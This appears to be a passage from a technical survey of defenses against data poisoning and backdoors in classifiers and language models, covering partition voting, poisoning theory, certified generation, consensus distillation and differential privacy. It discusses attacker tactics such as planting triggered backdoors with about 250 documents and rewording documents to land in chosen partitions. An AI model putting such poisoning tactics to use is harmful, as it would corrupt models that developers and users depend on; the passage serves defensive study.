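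The base models in these tests used strong regularization, a penalty that prevents a few labels from having much influence. When the penalty was very weak, more partitions improved the guarantee instead. In several other tests, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model.

Levine and Feizi had already reached a median of 392 flips on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 partitions and a different kind of base model, so EnsembleCert's result with 10 partitions is not a record. It shows that a defender with robust base models may not need hundreds of partitions.

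For now, the method is of little use against inserted documents. It covers only flipped labels, and its main results are for infinitely wide neural networks, whose training follows equations simple enough to analyze exactly. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tested networks of ordinary width, using an existing technique to bound how far the flips could move the parameters, but this technique gives much looser guarantees.

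If an equivalent proof for inserted text showed that changing any base model's vote took at least 100 poisoned documents, an attacker with 250 could change at most two votes, and five unanimous models would be enough to guarantee the prediction. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents failed to plant their gibberish backdoor, but their experiment covered one behavior and does not rule out a better attack.

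## Whether more clean data weakens a fixed-count attacker

A developer who wants to avoid the drawbacks of voting could try adding clean data until 250 poisoned documents no longer matter. Learning theory partly supports this approach. For an attacker who wants the model to misclassify one particular input, theorists have worked out how the lowest achievable error depends on the number of poisons, the amount of data and the complexity of the classifier. More clean data helps if the complexity stays fixed and the input is ordinary, but a backdoor attacker can choose an unusual input.

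### Diluting the poison

Gao and colleagues analyze training on a random sample of √(N/m) examples instead of the full dataset, where N is the size of the dataset and m is the number of poisoned examples. This sample contains √(m/N) poisoned examples on average, so the chance that it contains any is at most √(m/N). If 250 of a million examples are poisoned, the sample has about 63 examples and at most a 1.6% chance of containing a poisoned one. If 250 of a billion are poisoned, the sample has 2,000 examples and at most a 0.05% chance.

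As the dataset size N grows and the poison count m stays fixed, the sample gets larger and less likely to contain poison. If some number of clean examples is enough to learn the task, the sample eventually reaches that size. The same holds if m grows more slowly than N, because N/m still grows without limit.

This method discards almost all the data, gives no certificates, and works only if the attacker cannot predict the sample. Gao and colleagues get certificates by splitting the whole dataset into parts, training a model on each part, and taking a vote. The simplest version of their proof uses √(mN) parts, where m is the number of poisons and N is the number of examples. With 250 poisons in a billion examples, this gives 500,000 models trained on 2,000 examples each. The attacker can affect at most 250 of them, or 0.05%.

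### Why a constant share does more harm

If the attacker controls a constant share of the data, N/m stops growing and the argument fails. Gao and colleagues use a three-dimensional example to show how badly it fails. The data lie on two circles, one directly above the other. Each circle is one class, so a horizontal boundary halfway between them makes no mistakes. The attacker picks a target on the upper circle and flips the labels of all training examples in a short arc around it and in the arc on the opposite side of the lower circle. A tilted boundary fits the altered data perfectly but puts the target in the wrong class.

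The altered data look exactly like honest data for which the tilted boundary is correct. A learner that finds the right boundary from honest data must therefore get the target wrong. The attacker can do this for nearly any target, so the error under attack approaches 100%, even if the attacker's share of the data is tiny. The dataset only has to be large enough for the learner to learn the pattern in the arc.

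In the same geometry, a fixed-count attacker may need only one poisoned example if the developer trains a single classifier to fit every example. The attacker adds a copy of the target with the wrong label. No clean example lies exactly at the target or at the opposite point of the lower circle, so there is always a small gap around each point. A tilted boundary through these gaps fits all the data, including the poisoned copy, whereas any boundary that classifies the target correctly fails to fit the copy. More clean data narrows the gaps but never closes them, so the attack works at any N.

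Whether adding clean data weakens the attack therefore depends on how the developer trains the model. It helps when the method uses random samples or votes, but not when the learner must fit every training example. If the learner were allowed a few errors, the single poisoned copy would have no effect.

### The smallest achievable error

How much data the developer needs depends on the complexity of the classifier. A standard measure is the VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible combination. Straight lines have a VC dimension of three because they can divide three points in a plane in all eight ways, unless the points lie on one line, but can divide no set of four points in all sixteen ways. A more flexible class has a higher d and generally needs more examples to learn.

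*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proves that if some classifier in the class makes no mistakes on clean data, the smallest error a learner can guarantee against this attacker is proportional to dη, where η = m/N is the poisoned fraction. The learner that achieves this error again predicts by vote.

1. Split the data into about 7m parts and train one model on each. An attacker who replaces m examples reaches about one model in seven, and never more than one in six.
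2. Each model gets about N/(7m) examples. With a suitable learning method, its average error on clean data is at most d divided by that number, or 7dη.
3. If fewer than one sixth of the models were wrong about an input before the attack, fewer than one third are wrong after it, and the vote is still correct. At least one sixth of the models can be wrong on at most 6 × 7dη = 42dη of all inputs, so the error under attack cannot exceed that.

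This is consistent with the two-circle example, where a constant share of poison drives the error to nearly 100%. If η is constant, each model here gets the same number of examples however large the dataset becomes. The models never learn enough detail to pick up a very short arc, so the attack fails. Their accuracy on clean data also stops improving, so they fall outside Gao and colleagues' impossibility result, which covers only learners whose error on clean data can get arbitrarily low.

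For every learner, there is some dataset on which its error is at least a constant multiple of dη. Hanneke and colleagues construct such a dataset with one very common input and d − 1 rare ones, each of which appears m/2 times on average. When the target is a rare input, the attacker can relabel every copy at least half the time, leaving the learner to guess. The resulting error is at least dη/32 or 1%, whichever is smaller.

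The table shows both limits for an attacker with 250 examples and a class of classifiers with d = 1,000.

| Training examples (N) | dη | Error the vote guarantees (42dη) | Unavoidable error on the hardest data (dη/32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | No guarantee | 0.8% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.025 | No guarantee | 0.08% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0025 | 10.5% | 0.008% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.00025 | 1.05% | 0.0008% |

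The two limits are more than a thousandfold apart, so they give only a rough idea of the error at any one dataset size. But both are inversely proportional to N, so ten times as much clean data means a tenth of the error against a fixed-count attacker.

### When no classifier is perfect

Real data contain ambiguous inputs and honest labeling mistakes, so even the best classifier usually has some error. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can force even the best possible learner to have an excess error of about √(dη), ignoring constants and logarithms. Excess error is the error beyond that of the best classifier in the class. With 250 poisons and d = 1,000, it falls from 0.5 for a million examples to 0.016 for a billion. More clean data still helps, but reducing the excess error tenfold now takes a hundred times as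 much.

The square root comes from a problem about guessing coin tosses. The learner sees N tosses of a coin, of which the attacker may change a share η, and predicts one more toss. A good learner predicts whichever side the coin favors, so as the probability of heads rises from ½ − √η to ½ + √η, it must go from almost always predicting tails to almost always predicting heads. Because this change happens over a range of 2√η, somewhere in that range a shift of η, which the attacker can fake, changes the learner's probability of predicting heads by about √η.

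With d coins instead of one, the attacker puts all the poison on the coin the learner will have to predict. Each coin has about N/d tosses, so the attacker's share of that coin's tosses is m/(N/d) = dη. With 1,000 coins and a million tosses in total, each coin has about 1,000 tosses, and 250 poisoned tosses are a quarter of them. With a billion tosses in total, each coin has about a million, and 250 are 0.025% of them.

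The learner that achieves this rate chooses its classifier partly at random, favoring those with low error on the training set. The guarantee holds even if the attacker sees the random choices in advance. Without randomness, a learner has a tipping point where a few changed tosses reverse its prediction. Hanneke and colleagues had shown that an attacker can exploit this to raise the learner's error to at least twice that of the best classifier, which is close to 100% if the best classifier is hardly better than guessing. However, that attack takes on the order of √N changes, or roughly 32,000 in a dataset of a billion, so 250 would not be enough.

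Chornomaz and colleagues also show that more data does not eliminate the error if η stays the same. For every learner, there is a single data distribution on which the attacker can force an excess error of about √(dη) at infinitely many dataset sizes. More clean data helps against a fixed-count attacker only because it lowers η.

### Complexity that grows with the data

So far d has stayed the same while N grew. Since dη = m × d/N, for a fixed m it depends only on N/d, the number of training examples per unit of complexity. If the developer uses the extra data to train a more complex classifier, keeping d at N/1,000, the added clean data does not lower dη. With 250 poisons, dη is 0.25 at both a million and a billion examples.

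This resembles compute-optimal training, where the amount of text grows in proportion to the number of parameters. If a language model's complexity d, in this sense, also grows in proportion to its parameters, then N/d stays roughly constant, and so does the number of poisons that causes a given error. That would fit the near-constant poison counts in the pretraining experiments.

This is only an inference, because nobody has measured the VC dimension of these models, and the theorems cover classifiers with two classes. If each parameter counted as one unit of d, then dη would be 12,500 for 13 billion parameters, 260 million documents and 250 poisons. That is far above any possible error rate, so the bounds would guarantee nothing at any model size. At best, the formula explains how the required number of poisons changes with scale.

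The theorems don't fully explain the effect of adding clean data either. With d fixed, four times as much data should require about four times as many poisons to keep dη the same. But when Souly and colleagues varied only the amount of text, backdoors appeared after similar numbers of poisons. One possible reason is that the theorems describe the learner that best resists poison, and ordinary training doesn't produce that learner.

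### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The VC dimension describes the worst case for a whole class of classifiers. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose a rule for each individual input. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples that even the best learner needs to classify the input reliably. They conjecture that with a training set of N examples, no defense can tolerate more than about N/n poisons, ignoring constants. With more, an attacker who can insert and remove examples could make the prediction no better than a random guess.

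Intuitively, if there are N/n poisons among N examples, a random sample of n examples contains one poison on average, so a model that needs n examples to learn the task has trouble finding n that are all clean. For an input with n = 1,000, the limit of N/n is around 1,000 poisons in a dataset of a million and around a million in a dataset of a billion.

Wang and colleagues support the conjecture by considering two possible versions of the truth that differ in a share Δ of examples. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/Δ clean examples to tell the two apart. An attacker can make one look exactly like the other by changing about ΔN of the N training examples. If n, the number of clean examples the learner needs, is about 1/Δ, that is about N/n changes.

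They prove the rule for three kinds of task.

- In the easiest, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to find out which label goes with which group. With k groups, it needs on the order of k clean examples, and the attacker needs to poison a share of about 1/k.
- In the hardest, every input has its own unrelated label, so the learner has to memorize them all. The same relation holds, with the number of inputs in place of the number of groups.
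- In the third, each class forms a bell curve around its own center. An input that is almost as close to the second-nearest center as to the nearest takes more clean examples to classify, and correspondingly less poison to misclassify.

If the conjecture is true in general, partition voting is already close to the best possible defense. Divide the data into N/n parts, so that each model gets the n examples it needs. If the winning class gets a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up p₂, the vote withstands about

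(p₁ − p₂) × N/(2n)

insertions or deletions. With a million examples, n = 1,000, and shares of 70% and 10%, that is about 300. This differs from the conjectured limit only by a constant factor, provided the base models learn from as few examples as any learner could.

A developer can therefore improve the defense by finding a learner that needs less data. Wang and colleagues did this with data augmentation, which adds rotated, recolored or otherwise altered copies of the training images. On CIFAR-10, the base models reached similar accuracy with half as many original images, so the ensemble could have twice as many partitions, and it withstood roughly twice as many poisons. On German traffic signs, the base models needed a quarter to a third as many original images, and the ensemble withstood more than three times as many poisons.

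For a fixed task, n doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so N/n grows as the developer adds clean data, and an attacker with 250 poisons should eventually fall below the limit. This argument works only if clean examples can teach the learner the right answer for the input in question.

### A new trigger has no clean examples

In the memorization task, more clean data protects the learner by adding correct copies of the input under attack. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common inputs, each with its own unrelated label. In a dataset of a million examples, each input appears about 100 times. If an attacker inserts 250 copies of one input with the wrong label, they outnumber the correct copies, and a learner that goes by the majority gets that input wrong. In a dataset of 100 million, each input appears about 10,000 times, so the same 250 copies don't change the learner's answer.

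Protecting a rarer input takes more data, and a trigger that never appears in clean data has no correct copies, however large N is. In terms of the conjecture, as the input becomes rarer, n grows without limit and the number of poisons a defense can tolerate falls to zero.

An attacker can easily find a trigger that never occurs in ordinary text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token sequences. Dolma, a dataset of three trillion tokens, contains at most three trillion of them, so the chance that a randomly chosen sequence appears in it is below one in a trillion. With a hundred times as much text, the chance would still be below one in ten billion.

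The theorems of Gao, Hanneke, Chornomaz and their colleagues don't cover triggered inputs, because they assume the target comes from the same distribution as the clean training data. Like a limit on average error, their guarantees can hold even if the attacker succeeds on every triggered input. The theorems also give no reason to expect that the winning class's lead in a voting ensemble will be large enough to certify the prediction on such an input.

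However, a real model does not have to memorize every input separately. A triggered request is usually an ordinary request with a few extra tokens, and the clean data contain many similar requests, from which a model could learn to ignore those tokens. Whether the poison can still make the model respond to the trigger depends on how tightly the clean data constrain what it learns.

### Spare capacity

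Manoj and Blum measure this freedom by memorization capacity. A backdoor attack exists if the capacity is at least one, meaning that a model can memorize an extra group of triggered inputs and remain correct on ordinary data. If the capacity is zero, no attack can meet their definition of success, which requires the attack to work for any amount of clean data.

The poisoned examples act as a small training set for a second task, "give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present". The clean data contain no examples of that task, so they neither help nor interfere. How many examples the attacker needs is then an ordinary question about learning. Manoj and Blum prove that a number on the order of

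(d + log(1/δ)) / a

is enough, where a is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker accepts failure and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. N does not appear. The number is sufficient but not always necessary, and simple cases can need far fewer. The spam filter with an unused input needed only one.

Here a higher d raises the number of poisons that the proof requires, because a more flexible class may need more poison to learn the second task. In the results for ordinary targets, a higher d helps the attacker because the class needs more clean data to learn the main task. A model with spare capacity can also learn several second tasks at once. Manoj and Blum show that a memorization capacity of k lets the attacker plant k backdoors with different triggers.

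Three of their examples show when clean data can remove the spare capacity.

| Classifier and clean data | Memorization capacity |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier with D input dimensions, of which the clean data use only s | At least D − s |
| Linear classifier whose clean data fill every part of a solid convex region, with triggered inputs confined to that region | Zero |
| Classifier on a line segment that may switch labels up to d times, when the true rule switches s times and the clean data cover the whole segment | At least (d − s)/2, rounded down |

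In the first case, more data of the same kind doesn't change the D − s unused dimensions. If there are enough of them, a trigger that points in a random direction will probably work, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the clean data look like. Data that also varied in those dimensions could reduce the capacity, so a developer would gain more from adding such data than from adding more of the same kind.

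In the third case, the clean data already cover every region, but that is not enough to stop the attack if the classifier can switch labels more often than the true rule requires. Such a classifier can give a single point the wrong label and switch back immediately. Its error on ordinary data remains zero because the chance of drawing exactly that point is zero.

The theory gives no number for a language model, but it suggests why the clean text in the pretraining experiments offered so little protection. That text contained almost nothing about the trigger, and the models had enough spare capacity to learn the poisoned behavior.

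A developer can also restrict the classifier. Manoj and Blum consider a linear learner that must classify every example by a wide margin, and triggers too small to cross that margin. With enough clean and poisoned examples, the learner cannot fit them all, and its failure shows that someone tampered with the data. But this test works only if the learner could have fitted the clean data perfectly. If 0.1% of a billion examples contained honest mistakes, the learner would already fail on about a million of them, and another 250 failures from poisoning would be very hard to notice.

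## What partition guarantees cost for language models

Adding clean data may not protect a model against a new trigger, so a developer who wants a guarantee that holds up to a given number of poisoned examples has to return to partition voting. The certificates described so far cover classifiers, which choose one answer from a fixed list, whereas a language model writes a long sequence of tokens. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, February 2026) extends the certificates to generated text with an algorithm called Targeted Partition Aggregation. Its guarantees for fine-tuning can be strong, but every response takes far more computation. If a developer splits the pretraining data instead, the main drawback is that each model becomes much worse.

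### Why a vote on classes is not enough

One could treat each complete response as a class and have the models vote. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Responses with the same meaning would still differ in wording, so the votes would scatter and no response would have a large lead.

The models can vote on one token at a time instead, which turns each step into an ordinary classification problem. But the certificate for the tenth token assumes that the first nine stay the same. If the attacker can change the third token, every model continues from a different text, and the certificate for the tenth token no longer applies.

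Ghitu and Wicker certify a whole response using the smallest certified radius among its tokens, which belongs to the token with the narrowest lead in the vote. Suppose the smallest radius in a ten-token response is 30. An attacker with 30 poisoned examples cannot change the first token, so the vote on the second starts from the same text. The attacker cannot change the second token either, and the same reasoning applies to each token through the tenth.

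### Stability and validity

A response is stable against a given number of changes to the training data if that many changes cannot alter any of its tokens. This is often stricter than necessary, because a refusal that begins with "I" instead of "Sorry" is still a refusal. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also define validity, which means that the attacker cannot make the model produce any output on a list of harmful ones.

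Suppose 20 models vote on the first token of a response to a harmful request. Nine vote for "I", seven for "Sorry", four for "You" and none for "Sure". Switching two votes from "I" to "Sorry" changes the winner, so the response is not stable against two changes. Making it begin with "Sure" takes at least six changes. Moving four votes from "I" and two from "Sorry" leaves those tokens with five each and gives "Sure" six. Targeted Partition Aggregation calculates this minimum by repeatedly taking votes from the leading tokens.

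For a longer harmful phrase, the defender gives the models its beginning and calculates how many changes would force the phrase's next token. The certificate covers only the phrases on the defender's list, so ruling out "mix bleach with ammonia" does not rule out the same advice in different words. Validity is easier to use when the defender can list all the possible harmful outputs, as when a model chooses among software commands.

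### A guarantee against 249 changes

Ghitu and Wicker tested such a case, in which an AI agent had to choose the right software tool for a request. They split 50,000 training examples, covering 150 tools, into 500 partitions of 100 examples. They fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters, on each partition. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They counted any valid tool call other than the ensemble's choice as harmful.

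The median certified radius was 249, the highest possible with 500 models, so virtually all the models must have chosen the same tool for at least half of the test requests. An attack with 250 examples would be just outside this guarantee, but 501 partitions could cover it.

The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. A hundred examples per partition were evidently enough to improve the models, probably because they had already learned most of what they needed in pretraining. Ghitu and Wicker did not compare the ensemble with a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost by splitting the data is unknown.

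Training all 500 models took less than two hours on one graphics card. But a response took 150 seconds on the same card, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model, because the models ran one after another. With enough cards to run them all at once, the delay would fall to 0.3 seconds, but each response would still take about 500 times as much computation as a single model.

### Preference training with 20 partitions

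Ghitu and Wicker also tested preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They split a public dataset from Anthropic into 20 partitions, which limits the certified radius to nine. The table shows the share of prompts for which they could certify the first token of the response.

| Model | Stable against 1 change | Stable against 9 changes | Valid against 1 change | Valid against 9 changes |
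|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.6% | 45.5% | 100% | 54.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | 86.3% | 9.6% | 100% | 26.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 91.8% | 22.5% | 100% | 38.6% |

Adding a run-off between the two leading tokens raised stability against nine changes to between 42% and 62%. Longer responses were much harder to certify. With plain voting, an average of about six tokens were stable against one change, and less than one against nine.

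Ghitu and Wicker got better results when they considered 100 prompts together and asked how many the same poison could affect. Even with nine changes, at least 92% of the prompts were safe from the unsafe first token. This result is useful against an attacker who wants to do widespread damage, but the figures in the table are the relevant ones for an attack on a single prompt.

The researchers then tested an actual attack, poisoning 10% of the preference data so that the phrase "What do you think?" would make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla. The attack succeeded less often against the ensemble than against a single model in all 24 comparisons. In the case where the single model was most vulnerable, the ensemble reduced the success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%.

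The certificate cannot explain this improvement, because 10% of the data is far more than nine examples. The improvement may come partly from shorter training, since each model in the ensemble trained for only 250 steps, while the single model trained for 5,000. Each ensemble model therefore took about a twentieth as many steps on poisoned data, but it also had less time to learn anything else. Training a single model for 250 steps would have shown how much of the improvement came from shorter training.

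### What the fine-tuning guarantee leaves out

All the voters start from the same pretrained model, and the guarantee covers only the examples used to fine-tune it. If poisoned web text had planted a backdoor in the pretrained model, the attacker could win all 500 votes without adding any fine-tuning examples.

Ghitu and Wicker also describe triggered backdoors as an open challenge. As with classifiers, the defender can count the votes on a prompt that already contains the trigger, and a large enough lead would certify the response. But Ghitu and Wicker computed their certificates on ordinary prompts, so their results do not show how large the lead would be on a prompt with a trigger.

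### Splitting 260 billion tokens

To extend the guarantee to pretraining, a developer would have to train every voter from scratch on a separate part of the text. The largest training run by Souly and colleagues used 260 billion tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model. Splitting that text into 501 parts, the minimum for a radius of 250, leaves about 520 million tokens in each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a 26-million-parameter model.

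A formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gives a rough idea of how good such a model would be. They trained more than 400 language models and fitted the final loss L to

L = E + A/P^α + B/T^β,

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of training tokens. The loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity. E is the loss of an ideal model, which is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training.

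*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original constants fitted the data poorly, partly because the fitting procedure had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The table uses these to estimate the loss of one base model. The last two rows do the same for a dataset of three trillion tokens, the size of Dolma.

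| Training text | Number of models | Tokens per model | Parameters per model | Estimated loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 billion tokens | 1 | 260 billion | 13 billion | 2.10 | 8 |
| 260 billion tokens | 5 | 52 billion | 2.6 billion | 2.32 | 10 |
| 260 billion tokens | 501 | 0.52 billion | 26 million | 4.44 | 85 |
| 3 trillion tokens | 1 | 3 trillion | 150 billion | 1.94 | 7 |
| 3 trillion tokens | 501 | 6 billion | 300 million | 2.91 | 18 |

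When the smaller dataset is split into 501 parts, each model's perplexity is about ten times that of the single model. The models' vote might be better than any one model, as it was for images, but a radius of 250 requires all 501 models to agree on every token, and models this uncertain would seldom do so. Tolerating any disagreement at that radius would require more parts, which would make each model worse.

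The estimate does not depend much on the correction. The original constants, before rounding, give 2.07 for the single model and 4.29 for one of 501. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that different ways of counting a model's parameters make no meaningful difference to the fitted constants. Extrapolation is a bigger source of uncertainty. The smallest models in the original experiments had about 70 million parameters, and the smallest training sets had about 5 billion tokens. A model with 26 million parameters and 0.52 billion tokens is well below that range, and the single model for three trillion tokens is well above it.

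In the last two rows, the gap between the single model and one of the 501 models falls from 2.34 to 0.97 as the dataset grows, because each part contains more text.

### Using the computation that splitting saves

Splitting the pretraining text greatly reduces the computation needed for training, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Each of the 501 models has 1/501 of the single model's parameters and trains on 1/501 of its tokens, so training all of them takes about 1/501 as much computation as training the single model. Together they have 13 billion parameters, the same as the single model, so running all of them takes about as much computation as running that model.

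The developer could use the savings to train larger models that read their part of the text several times. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied this kind of training on 200 million tokens of web text. Repeating the text and enlarging the model gave a loss of 3.75 at best, because the model eventually began to memorize the text. With a penalty on large parameters up to about 30 times stronger than usual, the loss kept falling as the models grew. They estimated by extrapolation that it would approach 3.43, or 3.17 if they also combined many large models.

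The corrected formula gives a loss of about 5.5 for a compute-optimal model trained on 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues used different text, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that 4.44 is too pessimistic for a developer with spare compute.

For example, the developer could give each of the 501 models 1.4 billion parameters and train it on its part eight times, as Kim and colleagues did with their largest models. Training them all would take about 86% as much computation as training the single 13-billion-parameter model. Running them all would take about 54 times as much computation as running the single model, because they would have roughly 700 billion parameters in total.

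Better training cannot fully make up for the missing text. Kim and colleagues estimate that, with unlimited computation, their best method would do as well with 200 million tokens as the ordinary approach does with about five times as many. If the same held here, each part of 0.52 billion tokens would be equivalent to about 2.7 billion, or 1% of the whole dataset.

### Certified and likely protection

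The certificate requires such a large ensemble because it assumes that one poisoned document can take over a base model. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents planted a gibberish backdoor but 100 did not, so a much smaller ensemble might be enough in practice.

Suppose the developer splits the 260 billion tokens into five parts and trains a 2.6-billion-parameter model on each. If a hash function spreads the attacker's 250 documents evenly, each model trains on about 50 of them. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents failed to backdoor any model they tested, and both the model size and the amount of text here are within the range they tested. The attack would therefore probably fail on all five models. Each model's estimated loss would be 2.32, compared with 2.10 for the single model, and training all five would take a fifth of the computation.

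This extrapolation is untested, since nobody has reported training such an ensemble on poisoned text. The certificate for five models covers at most two inserted documents, and any protection beyond that depends on the planted behavior. The language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo took only 50 to 90 fine-tuning examples, so 50 per model would leave little or no margin.

An attacker could also write more poisoned documents. If it takes between 100 and 250 to compromise each model, 500 to 1,250 spread evenly would compromise all five. Even 1,250 documents of the usual length would be less than 0.001% of the text. Splitting the data into five parts means the attacker has to write up to five times as many documents, which may not deter someone who can generate web pages automatically.

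An attacker who knows the hash function needs fewer documents, because they can reword each one until it falls into the part they want. They then need to compromise only three of the five models, which takes 300 to 750 documents. With 250 documents they could put at most 83 in each of three parts, which is below the number that failed to compromise a model. The developer could prevent this targeting by keeping the hash function secret, which would not affect the certificate.

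The outcome of the vote also depends on the planted behavior. Compromised models that all produce the same command vote for the same tokens, but those that produce random text mostly vote for different ones. Two clean models that agree could therefore outvote three that produce gibberish.

### Making the vote cheaper

In fine-tuning, the main drawback is that every response requires running hundreds of full-sized models. Ghitu and Wicker tried training only the last three of the model's 16 layers in the tool-calling test. The first 13 layers are then identical in all 500 models, so the system computes their output only once. This cut response time from roughly 150 seconds to 25, but the median certified radius fell from 249 to 163 and accuracy fell from 67% to 54%.

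The models also voted on phrases of five tokens. Each model wrote a whole phrase before the vote, which cut the work of checking validity about fivefold. The certificates for early phrases were about as strong as those for single tokens, and some later phrases were more stable. Unfortunately, this is probably because the models often fell back on a standard refusal, which is easy to certify since every model words it the same way.

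Distillation would remove almost all the extra computation needed to run many models instead of one. It trains one model, the student, on text generated by other models, the teachers. Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight models into a student the size of one of them, and the student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement in loss. But all eight had trained on the same text, so a poisoned document could have affected every one of them. The ensemble also averaged the models' scores instead of counting votes, and a single compromised model can dominate an average by giving extreme scores.

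### Agreement between data sources

*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) combines distillation with a stricter rule for agreement. The method is meant for developers who get fine-tuning data from several known suppliers.

1. Fine-tune one teacher on the data from each source, starting from the same base model.
2. Have the teachers jointly write a new response to every prompt in the data. In the simplest version, each possible token gets the lowest probability that any teacher gives it, and the system rescales these probabilities so that they add up to one.
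3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the new responses.

If one teacher gives a token a probability of 90% and another gives it 1%, the token's score before rescaling is 1%. A behavior learned from only one source therefore rarely appears in the new responses.

In one test, two sources taught the model to end its responses with a joke, but each also taught it to begin with a different unwanted word. The student ended 94.1% of its 320 responses with a joke and never produced either unwanted word. It performed almost as well as the combined teachers and needed only one model run per token.

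Requiring every teacher to agree can also remove useful behavior. When only three of four sources taught the joke, it disappeared completely. When Narang and colleagues instead accepted tokens that three of the four teachers supported, the student produced the joke in 115 of 128 responses. But under the same rule, when three teachers had learned to give bad medical advice, 36 of 80 responses contained such advice.

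This method counts bad sources rather than bad documents, so a supplier controls one teacher whether it poisons 250 of its examples or all of them. The developer must know where each example came from, and more sources must teach the useful behavior than teach any unwanted one. Those conditions suit a few contracted suppliers much better than the open web, where one attacker can publish under many names. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker posing as several sources could defeat the method. They did not test attackers who adapt to it or unwanted behaviors that depend on a trigger.

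Their method comes with no certificate, but a student could in principle inherit one from a partition vote. Suppose the developer chooses prompts that the attacker cannot influence, and every response the ensemble writes to them is stable against 250 changes. The student's training data would then be the same with or without the poison. If training is deterministic and the base model is clean, so would the student, even on inputs that contain a trigger. A single unstable response would break this argument. In the preference-training tests with 20 partitions, plain voting kept even the first token stable against nine changes for fewer than half of the prompts.

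## Differential privacy as a limit on each example's influence

Partition voting limits a poisoned document's influence by keeping it away from most of the models. Differential privacy limits the document's influence on a single model, so the developer doesn't have to split the data or run hundreds of models for every response. Researchers developed it to protect people whose records are in a dataset, because a result that barely depends on one record reveals little about it. The same limit applies to a record planted by an attacker, but it weakens quickly as the attacker plants more records.

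### The definition

Private training deliberately uses randomness, so the same dataset can produce many different models. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, apply the standard definition to poisoning. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

P(D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(D′ gives a model in S) + δ.

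Under differential privacy, one example can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, plus a small extra probability δ. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 for a privacy parameter ε of 0.1 and 7.4 for ε = 2. Researchers call the guarantee "pure" if δ is zero and "approximate" otherwise.

S could be the set of all models in which a particular trigger works. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, because the inequality holds for every S. It also applies to the finished model rather than to average error or one prediction. If clean training almost never produces a model in S, training with one poisoned example almost never does either, provided ε and δ are small.

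### Clipping, noise and accounting

The usual method for neural networks is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Each training step works as follows.

1. Choose a random batch of examples and compute each example's gradient separately.
2. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise, and divide by the batch size. Use the result to update the parameters.
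4. Calculate how much this step adds to the total privacy loss.

*What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) gives the formula for steps 2 and 3, which in slightly different notation is

noisy average = (1/B) × [Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + noise].

Here B is the batch size and gᵢ is the gradient of example i. The noise for each parameter is Gaussian with standard deviation zC, where z is the noise multiplier.

Clipping ensures that one example can change the sum by at most C, and the noise hides changes of that size. Ordinary training often clips the gradient of the whole batch, which doesn't limit any single example's contribution. The accounting in step 4 factors in the random choice of batches, because an example has no direct effect on a training step whose batch doesn't contain it. The final ε covers all the training steps together.

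### From one example to 250

To extend the guarantee to m examples, replace them one at a time. Each replacement multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε and adds at most δ. Let p₀ be the probability that clean training produces a model with the backdoor. With m poisoned examples, the probability is at most

e^(mε) p₀ + δ (e^(mε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

In the pure case, only the first term remains. That term doesn't contain N, so the guarantee depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share.

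Ma and colleagues also work out the minimum number of examples an attacker must change. They score every model by how far it is from what the attacker wants. Under a pure guarantee, the attacker must change at least (ln τ)/ε examples to divide the expected score by τ. For ε = 0.1, a tenfold reduction takes at least 24 examples. A real attack may need many more.

To keep the factor e^(mε) at 2 for 250 examples, the defender needs ε = (ln 2)/250, or about 0.0028. A factor of 2 may be stricter than necessary. If clean training had a one-in-a-million chance of producing the backdoor, a factor of 1,000 would raise that chance to only 0.1%, and ε could be about 0.028. But such a small p₀ would be hard to establish for a large model, because measuring it directly would take millions of training runs on clean data.

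### The guarantee for VaultGemma

When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open language model pretrained entirely with differential privacy, at one billion parameters. Google has also privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters, according to *JAX-Privacy* (2026). Private fine-tuning does not protect against poison in the pretraining data.

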